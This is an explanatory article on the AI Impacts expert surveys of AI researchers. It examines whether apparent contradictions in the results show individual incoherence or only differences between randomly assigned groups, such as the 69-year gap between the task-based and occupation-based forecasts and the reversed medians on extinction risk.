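# Individual inconsistency and group differences in randomized surveys of AI researchers

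## The surveys, their questions and the contradictions in the results

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring questionnaire in which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will match human abilities and what will follow. The best-known puzzle in its results comes from the 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a combined forecast with a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation too.

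AI Impacts received answers to the question about tasks from 1,714 people and to the question about occupations from 774 others. It asked nobody both questions, so the conflicting dates don't prove that any individual researcher holds contradictory beliefs.

### The survey series

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the team writes to every author it can reach from a set list of publication venues. In the first two rounds, the list included two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 it has also included the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR.

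AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the survey offered a $50 reward for taking part and had 2,778 respondents from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to reduce self-selection by people with strong views about risk.

Researchers answered the most recent survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The organisation's notice of that publication gives the number of respondents but no forecast dates. The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, which also reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the companies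 building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues on the list. Forecasts nearly two years old are a poor guide to what researchers expect today, but their age matters much less for whether the answers are consistent with one another.

### Two milestones and two ways of asking for a date

The question about tasks concerns high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Respondents read that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerns full automation of labor, or FAOL, which arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility,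 not adoption". A job therefore counts as automatable once a machine could do it, even if every employer still prefers a person.

For either milestone, AI Impacts collects dates in one of two ways. Put in plain words, the questions run like this:

- **Fixed-probabilities wording:** "In how many years will the chance that HLMI exists reach 50%?" The respondent also gives the number of years for 10% and for 90%.
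- **Fixed-years wording:** "What is the chance that HLMI will exist 20 years from now?" The respondent also gives the chance for 10 years and for 40 years.

Half the respondents get the first wording and half get the second. Each person keeps the same wording throughout the survey to reduce confusion.

Both wordings yield three pairs of a year and a probability from each person. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then average all the respondents' curves. The "50% date" in the headlines is the year in which the average curve passes 50%. It's possible that hardly anyone in the survey would have named that year.

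| Survey round | Respondents in the whole survey | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | after 2121 | over 60 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (2059 in the first publication) | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The FAOL date given for the 2016 survey is only a lower limit, inferred from a remark by Grace and colleagues that the gap exceeded sixty years in each of the first three rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, lists a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, which would be 2116. The median answer can differ a good deal from the date on an averaged curve, and it is a coincidence that 2116 matches the 2023 figure.

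The two HLMI dates for 2022, 2059 and 2060, come from the same answers. The result moved by a year because the team changed some code and cleaned the data better between rounds. Portfolio still gives 2059, while the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 date as 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which implies 2060. A one-year difference between two accounts of the survey can be ignored. The 2024 row relies on one press report, but that report's HLMI dates for the earlier rounds match those AI Impacts published, which is some reason to trust the new ones.

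Over the four rounds, the HLMI date moved 19 years closer. Within any single round, asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) makes the date at least 56 years later. The choice of question has therefore changed the headline date more than eight years of AI news, including the release of ChatGPT. The gap is much wider for the 50% dates than for the 10% dates, which in 2023 were only ten years apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

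### What counts as a contradiction

Suppose a school planning a sports day wants to know what weather parents expect. It has two questions: "What is the chance that it rains at some point tomorrow?" and "What is the chance that it rains tomorrow afternoon?"

Rain at some point in the day is at least as likely as rain in the afternoon, because the day includes the afternoon. This is a coherence rule, a constraint that logic or probability puts on one person's answers. Answers can follow the rule and still be inaccurate, as when a parent says 90% to both questions and the day stays dry. If a mother called Ruth says 30% for rain at some point in the day and 50% for rain in the afternoon, her answers break the rule whatever the weather does. This is called individual incoherence, and the school found it through a within-respondent comparison, which compares two answers from the same person.

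Now suppose the school shortens the survey by tossing a coin to decide whether each parent is asked about the day or the afternoon. The parents asked about the day average 30%, and those asked about the afternoon average 50%. This is a between-respondent comparison, and the two numbers look as absurd together as Ruth's did. But Ruth has now answered only one question. If she said 30% for the day and her neighbour said 50% for the afternoon, they disagree about the weather, but neither has said anything incoherent.

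The coin toss, or random assignment, still lets the school compare the groups fairly. If parents chose their own question, the gloomy ones might all pick the one about the afternoon. A coin toss spreads gloomy and cheerful parents over both groups, apart from luck. When the version of a question causes a difference in answers, researchers call this a wording effect or a framing effect.

The coin decides which question each parent is asked, so the school hears only one of each parent's two potential answers. Ruth has one answer she would give about the day and one she would give about the afternoon, and the school can't tell whether the pair breaks the rule without hearing both.

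AI Impacts deliberately randomizes which questions each person gets, and which versions of them. Asking each person only some of the questions lets the team cover more topics in a short survey. Using different versions of a question lets it detect contradictions in the results, by checking whether answers shift with choices that shouldn't matter. The early rounds turned up such shifts, so the team kept all the versions in later ones.

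### Three contradictions

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is the largest of the contradictions, but the rule that makes it a contradiction is the least certain. Grace and colleagues argue that reaching HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already arrived or to suggest that it is close. If so, a person's date for FAOL should be no later than their date for HLMI, or at most slightly later. They also list several possible explanations for the gap. People disagree about how tasks relate to occupations. Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or may have dated the actual adoption of machines despite the instruction not to. Those who got the FAOL question had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Considering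 these hard cases might have led them to give later dates.

A coherent person could also give different dates for HLMI and FAOL because only the HLMI question tells people to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". A researcher might think HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2116 if there is no such disruption. She could still give FAOL a 50% chance by that year if she saw at least a 37.5% chance of a disruption happening first (62.5% × 80% = 50%). Her view of the century would be bleak but coherent. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, and according to Portfolio, the team was still unsure after the 2024 round.

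The two wordings of the timing question produce a smaller contradiction, but the rule it breaks is much firmer. In 2023, respondents given the fixed-years wording reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years, while those given the fixed-probabilities wording reached it after 17. Both groups were given the same milestone, definition and assumption about disruption. If a researcher thinks that the chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 17 years, then her answer to "What is the chance 17 years from now?" has to be 50%. A dispute about what an occupation is can't explain the difference. The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in the earlier rounds, so the 2023 result was not peculiar to one sample. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, and the team weights them equally in the combined forecast, which has a headline date of 2047.

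The third case concerns risk. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Others gave the probability that this happens because people can't control advanced AI. Again, no respondent saw both questions. As with the question about afternoon rain, the second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way the disaster could happen. Yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general.

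The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, put the abstract of the 2023 survey under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Grace and colleagues themselves count the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They argue that if a seemingly unimportant change to a question moves the answer a long way, even the average answer to any one version is a doubtful guide to the future.

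That is a criticism of the averages, and it can be correct whether or not individual researchers are consistent. The claim that AI researchers hold incoherent beliefs concerns pairs of answers from the same researcher. Almost none of these comparisons contain such pairs, so almost all of them can show only that groups of researchers gave different answers.

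## Finding out which respondents answered which questions

Whether a researcher could have answered two particular questions depends on her route through the survey, which was mostly random. Grace and colleagues include a flow diagram of the possible routes for 2023 in their preprint. The AI Impacts FAQ has a map of the same routes, with the number of people who got each question. Either one can show whether the same person could have answered both questions, which is worth checking before calling two results contradictory.

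### How to read the flow diagram

A respondent starts at the introduction and passes through a series of stages. Where a stage splits horizontally, the software randomly assigned each person to one part, and a percentage shows the share who got each part. Two questions side by side are alternatives, so nobody answered both, but the same person could get questions from different stages.

The draws at different stages were independent, so multiplying the shares of respondents who got each question gives the approximate size of that overlap. About half the respondents rated a list of worries about AI, and about half got the most general question on extinction, so about a quarter (some 670 people) should have answered both. The exception is the wording of the timing questions, which the software drew once for each person and used throughout.

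Response counts can't replace the diagram, because they don't show which respondents answered both of two questions. In 2023, 1,329 people answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and 1,322 answered one about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Each group is about half the sample. The two groups could be nearly identical, have nobody in common, or be separate random draws that share about a quarter of the sample.

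Grace and colleagues omitted some random choices within the blocks from the diagram, so readers also need the descriptions of the individual questions.

### One respondent's route

Suppose that Lena, an AI researcher, opens the survey in October 2023. The software gives her the fixed-years wording and asks her about HLMI rather than FAOL. The HLMI question received 1,714 usable answers, and the FAOL question received 774. The team chose the size of each group partly by how important it thought the question was.

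Her colleague Marco is assigned to the other group, so he has to estimate when the four set occupations and one of his own choosing could be automated before he reaches FAOL. If he also has the fixed-years wording, the last of his three dates is 50 years away instead of Lena's 40. Grace and colleagues explain that this mismatch got into an earlier round by mistake and that they kept it for consistency.

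Both of them also estimate when AI will be able to do four specific tasks, which the software draws from a list of 39. Lena gets folding laundry, wiring a new house, writing a bestselling novel and beating the best human players at Angry Birds. People outside the HLMI side must have answered these questions too, even though HLMI is the question about tasks. Each task received around 250 estimates, or about 9,750 in total. At four per person, that takes roughly 2,440 people, far more than the HLMI side had.

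In the one question Lena can't skip, she has to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts counts 2,704 answers to this question. Half of the sample, including Lena, first rated eleven concerns, such as deepfakes and economic inequality. Marco is in the other half, so he answers without having just thought about those concerns.

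Fewer people see some of the other blocks, and Lena may not see any of them. For example, only 912 people said whether they expect users in 2028 to be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

Towards the end, everyone gets one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. One asks about AI advances in general (1,321 answers), one about loss of control (661), and one about AI advances within the next 100 years (655). Lena draws the one about control, then finishes with some questions about herself. The team estimates that respondents take a median of 16 minutes to complete the survey.

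### Which pairs of answers exist

Lena has now given some pairs of answers that a coherence rule connects. She has forecast the timing of both HLMI and four tasks. She has given probabilities for an extremely bad outcome of HLMI and for a catastrophe through loss of control. She has never seen FAOL, the fixed-probabilities wording or the other two extinction questions.

The table sorts the main pairs in the 2023 survey by whether anyone answered both questions. The counts above zero are upper limits, because some people skipped a question or gave an answer the analysts couldn't use.

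| Pair of questions | Coherence rule | Did anyone answer both? | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL | FAOL comes no later than HLMI, or only slightly later (disputed) | No | 0 |
| HLMI in the fixed-years and the fixed-probabilities wording | Both describe the same curve, so they must give the same 50% date | No | 0 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, and from loss of control | Loss of control can't be the more probable | No | 0 |
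| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances at any time, and within 100 years | "Within 100 years" can't be the more probable | No | 0 |
| FAOL and five single occupations | FAOL can't come before any one occupation | Yes | Up to 774 |
| HLMI and four single tasks | HLMI can't come before a task that human workers do | Yes | Up to 1,714 |
| Overall impact of HLMI and one extinction question | Extinction shouldn't be much more probable than an "extremely bad" outcome (loose) | Yes | Up to 2,637 |
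| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 | "Within 30 years" can't be the less probable | Yes | Up to 297 |
| The three points one person gives for a milestone | The chance can't fall as the years pass | Yes | Up to 2,752 |

The three well-known contradictions all have a zero in the last column. The survey does contain many pairs of answers from the same person, which can show whether individuals break other rules, but these pairs involve less well-known comparisons.

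Some of those pairs are also less useful than their counts suggest. Up to 1,714 people gave dates for both HLMI and some tasks, but each person saw only four of the 39 tasks, so only about 175 people gave dates for both HLMI and any particular task, such as folding laundry.

The rule for tasks has exceptions too. One task on the list is solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. If Lena thinks no human will ever do that, she can coherently expect HLMI before a machine solves such a problem, because HLMI only requires machines to outperform human workers. This exception doesn't apply to wiring a house, which human workers already do.

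The rule for overall impact is looser still. Lena might give 5% to an extremely bad outcome and 10% to extinction through loss of control. Only her first answer assumes that HLMI exists, so both numbers could be right if she thought that cruder systems were more dangerous than HLMI. That view would be unusual, so these answers are a reason to ask Lena what she meant before calling her incoherent.

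The team also split respondents between HLMI and FAOL in earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues report 461 answers for HLMI and 202 for FAOL in 2022, and 259 and 97 in 2016. The 2016 counts were made before any data cleaning and add up to 356, four more than the 352 respondents reported for that round. Either the counts come from slightly different versions of the data or a few people answered both questions, but four people are too few to matter. The averaged 50% date for FAOL in 2016 is 2138 in the preprint and 2136 in the journal, 77 and 75 years after the date for HLMI.

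### Why the team splits questions, and what it loses

Splitting the questions saves each respondent a lot of work. Lena gave 12 numbers. Forecasting all 39 tasks would have required 117, three for each task, or 234 if she had answered in both wordings.

In one of the 2023 splits, the team tested whether it could update the list of examples in its question about AI safety research. Half the people who got the question saw the old list, and the other half saw a list with one more example, about reducing bias in AI models. The average answers hardly differed, so Grace and colleagues merged the two groups. If each person had seen both lists, some would have noticed the extra example and wondered what the team wanted from them.

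The drawback is that nobody knows what Lena would have said about FAOL. The team could easily have asked her in October 2023, but if it wrote to her today, she would give the opinion she holds after three more years of AI progress. The anonymised answers are public, but Lena's contain no date for FAOL. A researcher could pair her with a similar respondent who did get the FAOL question, but the result would be a guess that couldn't be checked, because nobody answered both questions. A bigger sample doesn't solve the problem either. The 2023 round had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 round, and there was still nobody who answered both.

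The missing pairs also weaken an argument that AI Impacts makes in its FAQ. It argues that if researchers put the chance of disaster within 100 years at 5%, they presumably put the chance of disaster at any time at 5% or more. This is true of every researcher who follows the coherence rule. But by the same reasoning, the median of 10% for loss of control would imply a median of at least 10% for AI advances in general, allowing for chance differences between the groups, and the people who got the general question gave a median of 5%. Using one group's answers to infer another's assumes that individuals are coherent, and the survey has no pairs with which to check that here. The conclusion that the median researcher sees a risk of at least 5% still has support from direct answers to the general question.

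### Common misreadings

AI Impacts says it deliberately gave most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so a small number of answers doesn't mean that most people refused to answer, as some readers have concluded. For example, the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) has 774 answers in a survey of 2,778 people, which looks as if seven in ten skipped it. Excluding demographic, write-in and follow-up questions, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even for the question people skipped most often, about the number of years until machines could do an AI researcher's job, 90% of those who saw it answered.

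The counts are slightly lower after data cleaning because the analysts discarded answers to timing questions that were incomplete, non-numerical or logically impossible. Based on figures in the journal version by Grace and colleagues, this removed at most 1,356 of 17,793 answers, or about 8%.

The three versions of the question about extinction together have 2,637 answers, from 95% of all respondents. The claim that only a handful of researchers answered comes from the same misreading. A reader who finds the 655 answers about the next 100 years, and misses the other two versions, will think that three quarters of the sample did not answer. The question about overall impact, which mentions extinction as an example, has answers from 97%. Very few people can have left the survey in protest, since 95% reached the final page.

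Other readers make the opposite mistake and treat one group's answers as everybody's. Even the organisers' summaries make this easy. The AI Impacts results page describes "asking each participant one of three related questions" about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do research speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. The three questions have 299, 298 and 282 answers, which makes 879 people, about a third of the sample. "Each participant" can therefore only mean each person whom the software sent to that part of the survey.

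The abstract of the journal version is more likely to mislead, because many people will read nothing else. Grace and colleagues begin it by saying that 2,778 researchers gave predictions, then report the 50% date for tasks and, in the next sentence, the one for occupations. They explain only in the body of the paper that most questions went to only some of the participants. A reader who stops at the abstract will naturally assume that all 2,778 researchers gave both dates, but each date comes from a separate, smaller group.

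Readers could make the same mistake with the abstract's statement that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 38% comes from the question about overall impact, which nearly everyone answered, while the 51% comes from the 661 people who were asked about loss of control. That 51% is about 340 researchers.

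## What a difference between two randomly assigned groups shows

Lena answered the extinction question about loss of control but not the one about AI advances in general. Because the software chose the question at random, it is fair to compare the people who got hers with those who got the general one. The comparison can show how much the choice of question changes the average answer, but not how many people's answers it changes.

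### Potential answers

Suppose Lena would say 20% if the survey asked her about loss of control and 10% if it asked her about AI advances in general. The 10-point difference between these potential answers is the wording effect for Lena, and it means her answers are incoherent. The survey asks her only about loss of control, so it records only the 20%.

A person breaks the coherence rule if their answer to the question about loss of control (B) is higher than their answer to the general question (A).

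Opinions vary with background. Grace and colleagues found, for example, that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. But random assignment, like the coin toss among the parents, gives both groups roughly the same mix of people.

The As and Bs that the survey collects are therefore fair samples of all respondents' As and Bs, including Lena's. Analysts can use them to estimate the average, median and spread of the answers that all respondents would have given to each question.

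They can also estimate the average wording effect without knowing the effect for any one person. Suppose Marco would say 5% to both questions. The effect is 10 points for Lena and zero for Marco, an average of 5. The average B is 12.5% and the average A is 7.5%, also a difference of 5 points. The average of the differences always equals the difference between the averages, so it doesn't matter which B belongs to which A. In 2023, the two groups averaged 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI advances in general, so the estimated average wording effect is 3.2 points.

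But an analyst has to know which B belongs to which A to count the people who break the rule. The table shows the potential answers of ten imaginary researchers. The last two columns contain the same ten numbers in different orders.

| Researcher | AI advances in general (A) | Loss of control (B) if everyone shifts a little | Loss of control (B) if one person shifts a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0% | 5% | 50% |
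| Ben | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Chen | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Dita | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Emil | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Farah | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Goran | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Hana | 35% | 40% | 35% |
| Ivo | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Jun | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Average | 22.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| People who break the rule | | 10 | 1 |

Ten people are too few for a random split to produce two matching halves, so imagine a survey of 10,000 researchers, with 1,000 like Ana, 1,000 like Ben and so on, where each question goes to a random half. Whichever of the last two columns is true, about a tenth of the people asked about loss of control say 5%, a tenth say 10%, and so on up to 50%. Every average, median and graph is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the results whether all the researchers are incoherent or only a tenth of them.

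The results do show that not everyone is coherent, because if everyone were, the average B couldn't be higher than the average A. The minimum share is the smallest proportion of rule-breakers that fits the two sets of answers. In this example, it is one in ten.

An analyst could get a definite answer by assuming that everyone keeps the same rank from least to most worried, which produces the column in which everyone shifts a little. That assumption may be reasonable, but the survey results would look the same if it were false.

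When two groups differ little, it is just as hard to tell how individuals were affected. Grace and colleagues tested the extra example of AI safety research and found a gap between the two groups of 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). If the added example had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 56% of the time. But the averages would also match if the example made some people favor safety research more and others favor it less, to the same extent.

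### Was the difference on extinction due to chance?

Even if a change of wording affects nobody, two random groups will have slightly different averages. Before looking for a psychological explanation of the answers on extinction, it is worth checking whether luck could have produced them. Grace and colleagues report these results for the two questions:

| Round | Question | Answers | Average | Standard deviation | Median |
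|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI advances in general | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% |
| 2022 | Loss of control | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% |
| 2023 | AI advances in general | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% |
| 2023 | Loss of control | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% |

In 2022 the averages differed by 4.8 points. The standard error says how large a difference luck typically produces between groups of this size. To calculate it, square each group's standard deviation, divide by the number of answers, add the two results and take the square root:

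√(22.1² ÷ 149 + 26.2² ÷ 162) = √(3.28 + 4.24) ≈ 2.7 points

The observed difference is about 1.75 times its standard error (4.8 ÷ 2.74), a ratio called z. If the wording had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time. Many researchers treat a result as more than luck only if that figure is below 5%, so the 2022 difference alone is weak evidence that the wording had an effect.

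The 2023 difference was smaller, at 3.2 points, but the groups were much larger:

√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) = √(0.40 + 1.02) ≈ 1.2 points

That makes z about 2.7, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 0.7% of the time. The survey has three versions of the extinction question and so three pairs to compare, which makes it more likely that at least one pair will differ this much by chance. Multiplying 0.7% by three is a cautious way to allow for this, and the result is still only about 2%.

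The two rounds also support each other because the software assigned the questions afresh each time. Averaging the two differences, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an estimate of about 3.5 points with a z of about 3.2. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 500 attempts.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* suggests two explanations for the higher median on loss of control. One is noise, since different random groups answered the questions. The other is the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how probable something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Humans losing control of their machines is a familiar story, while "future AI advances" brings nothing in particular to mind. Noise was a sensible explanation for the 2022 figures, but it is much less convincing after 2023.

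Two groups' average answers can differ by more than chance would likely produce without contradicting each other. The largest gap in 2023 was between the average answers to the question about loss of control (19.4%) and the question about AI advances within the next 100 years (14.4%). The gap has a z of about 3.8, but a coherent person could give both answers. People might lose control of AI 150 years from now, and a disaster within the century might have a cause other than loss of control, so neither event includes the other.

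### Why the medians exaggerate the difference

The median estimate is 10% for loss of control and 5% for a disaster from AI advances in general, which makes loss of control look twice as likely, but the means are much closer together. People round their answers to numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median tends to jump from one round number to the next.

In 2023, about 340 of the 661 people asked about loss of control answered 10% or more. If ten of them had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%, and the reversal in the medians could have disappeared. The average would have dropped by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

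The answers are also lopsided. Nobody can answer below 0%, most people give low numbers, and a minority give very high ones. The z calculation still works reasonably well with groups of hundreds, but other tests depend less on the shape of the distribution.

A permutation test reassigns people to groups at random, as the survey software did. Suppose three people answer the general question with 1%, 5% and 5%, and three others answer the one about loss of control with 10%, 10% and 50%. If the wording made no difference to anyone, each person would have given the same answer in either group, and chance would have determined only which group they were in. There are 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three. Only one puts the three highest answers in the group asked about loss of control, so chance would produce a gap this large in this direction one time in 20. For the 1,982 answers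 to the two questions in 2023, a computer would shuffle people between the groups thousands of times and count how often the gap reached 3.2 points.

A rank test sorts all the answers from lowest to highest and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It counts an answer of 90% only as one of the highest, so a few very alarmed people can't dominate the result. Anyone could run both tests on the public answers from 2023.

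An ordinary average of the dates would be useless because some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years, and Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100 million years. One such answer among the 774 for FAOL would raise the average by about 129,000 years. The team therefore compared the 2022 and 2023 dates using Yuen's test, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and averages the rest.

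That test also gives a rough idea of how much luck affects the FAOL dates. Among people given the fixed-probabilities wording, the 50% date for FAOL was 37.5 years sooner in 2023 than in 2022, with a margin of error of about 24 years either way. Much of that uncertainty must come from the 2022 group, which was about a quarter the size of the 2023 group. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, because that gap is much larger than the margin of error and a wide gap has appeared in all four rounds, each with its own random assignment.

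The published figures for 2024 don't show whether the reversal on extinction happened again. According to Portfolio, the median for AI advances in general rose to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. The article gives no separate figure for loss of control. The average across all three versions was 18.2%, so the other two combined must have averaged about the same as the general one. All three averages could have been nearly equal, or loss of control could again have been higher and the 100-year version lower, as in 2023.

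### What else differed between the HLMI and FAOL groups

If two randomly assigned groups answer differently and chance has been ruled out, something about the version each group received caused the difference. If the versions differ in several ways, the comparison shows only the combined effect of those differences.

Grace and colleagues mention an extreme example from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others. College graduates gave probabilities for an existential catastrophe from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the researchers asked in a different way. AI Impacts explains that the people who gave the low answers first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The examples, the format, or both might have lowered the answers.

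The questions on HLMI and FAOL differ in even more ways, and Grace and colleagues call the gap a wording effect only to the extent that the two are the same event. Several of the possible explanations would make the answers coherent, so it matters how much of the 69-year gap each could explain.

The HLMI question's assumption that nothing disrupts science could explain the gap between the 50% dates quite well, but not the gap between the 10% dates. The FAOL forecast reaches 10% in 2037. By then, the HLMI forecast is about halfway between its 10% date (2027) and its 50% date (2047), so suppose it is 30%. For disruption alone to reduce that 30% to 10%, it would need a two-in-three chance of arriving before HLMI and within 14 years of the survey. Few people expect a disruption that likely and that severe. It would have to be far worse than COVID-19, which didn't set AI back by decades. Respondents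 would also have needed to think of it themselves, because the FAOL question doesn't mention disruption.

Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents had considered several jobs, including one they chose because they expected it to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs people named into categories, and the most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many respondents had therefore just been thinking about work much like their own. Someone who has spent a few minutes on the hardest parts of her job may well give a later date for all jobs. If this explains the gap, it is a true wording effect, because thinking about surgeons doesn't change when machines will be able to replace them. It still wouldn't show which date is better, since the job questions may have made people too pessimistic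 about automation or reminded them of obstacles that the HLMI group overlooked.

People may have taken "task" to mean something done at a computer and "occupation" to include physical work. But respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, or by about 2040. Some physical work, such as surgery, is harder than wiring, but it would have to delay automation by another three quarters of a century to explain a date of 2116.

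"Task" can also suggest something with clear instructions and a clear end, such as translating a text or folding a shirt. A head teacher's job includes many such tasks, but she also has to notice when a new colleague is struggling and decide whether to intervene. A respondent could consistently believe that machines will be able to do every well-defined task by 2047 but will still be unable to run a school decades later. This is one of the better explanations because it doesn't require improbable events or misread instructions. But it conflicts with the survey's definition of HLMI if "every task" includes large and vague ones.

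Some respondents may have dated the adoption of full automation rather than its feasibility, despite the instruction, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really expect people to have AI that does everything better and leave it effectively unused for several generations. That would be an odd forecast, because employers would have to keep paying people for about 70 years to do work that machines could do better at lower cost. Laws, unions and customers' preferences might protect some occupations for that long, though, and a few protected occupations would be enough to delay FAOL, which covers all of them. A respondent who expects judges and ministers to remain human by law could give a very late date for adoption without expecting most people to keep their jobs.

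More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Some respondents may have thought of narrow tasks and others of adoption, and the questions about jobs may also have pushed everyone's dates back a little. The comparison measures only the combined effect.

An experiment could separate the effects of some of the differences between the HLMI and FAOL questions. The team could include or omit the assumption about disruption, include or omit the questions about particular jobs, and ask about either tasks or occupations, which makes eight versions. In 2023, HLMI and FAOL had 2,488 usable answers between them, enough for about 311 people per version. If FAOL without the job questions produced dates close to those for HLMI, the job questions would be responsible for most of the gap. To find out whether people were thinking of narrow tasks or adoption, the team would also need to ask them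 what they had in mind. Each person would still see only one version, so the experiment couldn't show whose answers were incoherent.

The two questions on extinction are much easier to compare. They come at the same point in the survey and differ mainly in that one asks about "future AI advances" and the other about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Even here, a coherent person might give a higher number for loss of control if she misread the question. It asks for the probability that people will be unable to control AI and that this will cause a disaster, but she might assume the inability and estimate only the chance that it would lead to disaster. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that people will be unable to control AI, and a 50% chance that this would be disastrous, she should answer 10% but would answer 50%. The average difference of 3.2 points could come from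 a few people misreading the question this way, or from many people finding a specific disaster easier to imagine.

### People who dropped out, skipped questions or never replied

Random assignment makes two groups comparable when they are assigned. If one version of a question then leads a certain kind of person to drop out, the remaining groups may differ for that reason alone.

Dropouts and skipped questions could have done little to bias the 2023 survey, since nearly everyone reached the final page and people skipped few of the questions they saw. AI Impacts also tested the claim that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% risk of extinction or something similar against a worst case. It assumed that the 5% of respondents who left early were the least worried of all, and that the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer at the 45th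 percentile of the recorded responses, which is still 5%.

That calculation supports the overall median, but in the worst case for a comparison between two versions, the two groups are missing people with opposite views. About 5% of respondents gave no answer to any version of the extinction question. If both groups lost 5% of their members, and everyone missing from the general group would have said 100% while everyone missing from the loss-of-control group would have said 0%, the averages would be about 20.4% for AI advances in general and 18.4% for loss of control, which would remove the contradiction.

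Dropout could in principle explain the whole 3.2-point difference, but only if the people missing from the general group were about 61 percentage points more worried, on average, than those missing from the other group, which would be an extraordinary gap. Most of the missing people also seem to have left before reaching this question, which comes near the end, so it probably didn't cause them to leave.

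Dropout is a slightly bigger concern for HLMI and FAOL. About 290 of the 2,778 respondents have no usable answer to either question, because they skipped it or because the analysts discarded what they wrote. The FAOL group also had more questions to answer, including the one that people skipped most often. AI Impacts also says that around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, after seeing at most three pages. The completion figures exclude them because they don't count as respondents. If the longer set of FAOL questions made more of these people leave, the two groups of respondents already differed a little at the start.

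Missing answers would have to bias the results heavily to close a gap of 69 years. Suppose everyone in the missing tenth of the HLMI group thought HLMI was impossible, and everyone in the missing tenth of the FAOL group thought FAOL had already arrived. The corrected 50% dates would then be the years when the published forecasts reach about 56% for HLMI and 44% for FAOL. These dates would be closer together, but the FAOL forecast takes 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, so it is very unlikely to reach 44% anywhere near as early as the HLMI forecast reaches 56%.

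The response rate in 2023 was 15%, so the researchers who never opened the survey are a much larger group. Their absence doesn't bias the comparison between versions, because the software assigned questions only to people who had opened the survey.

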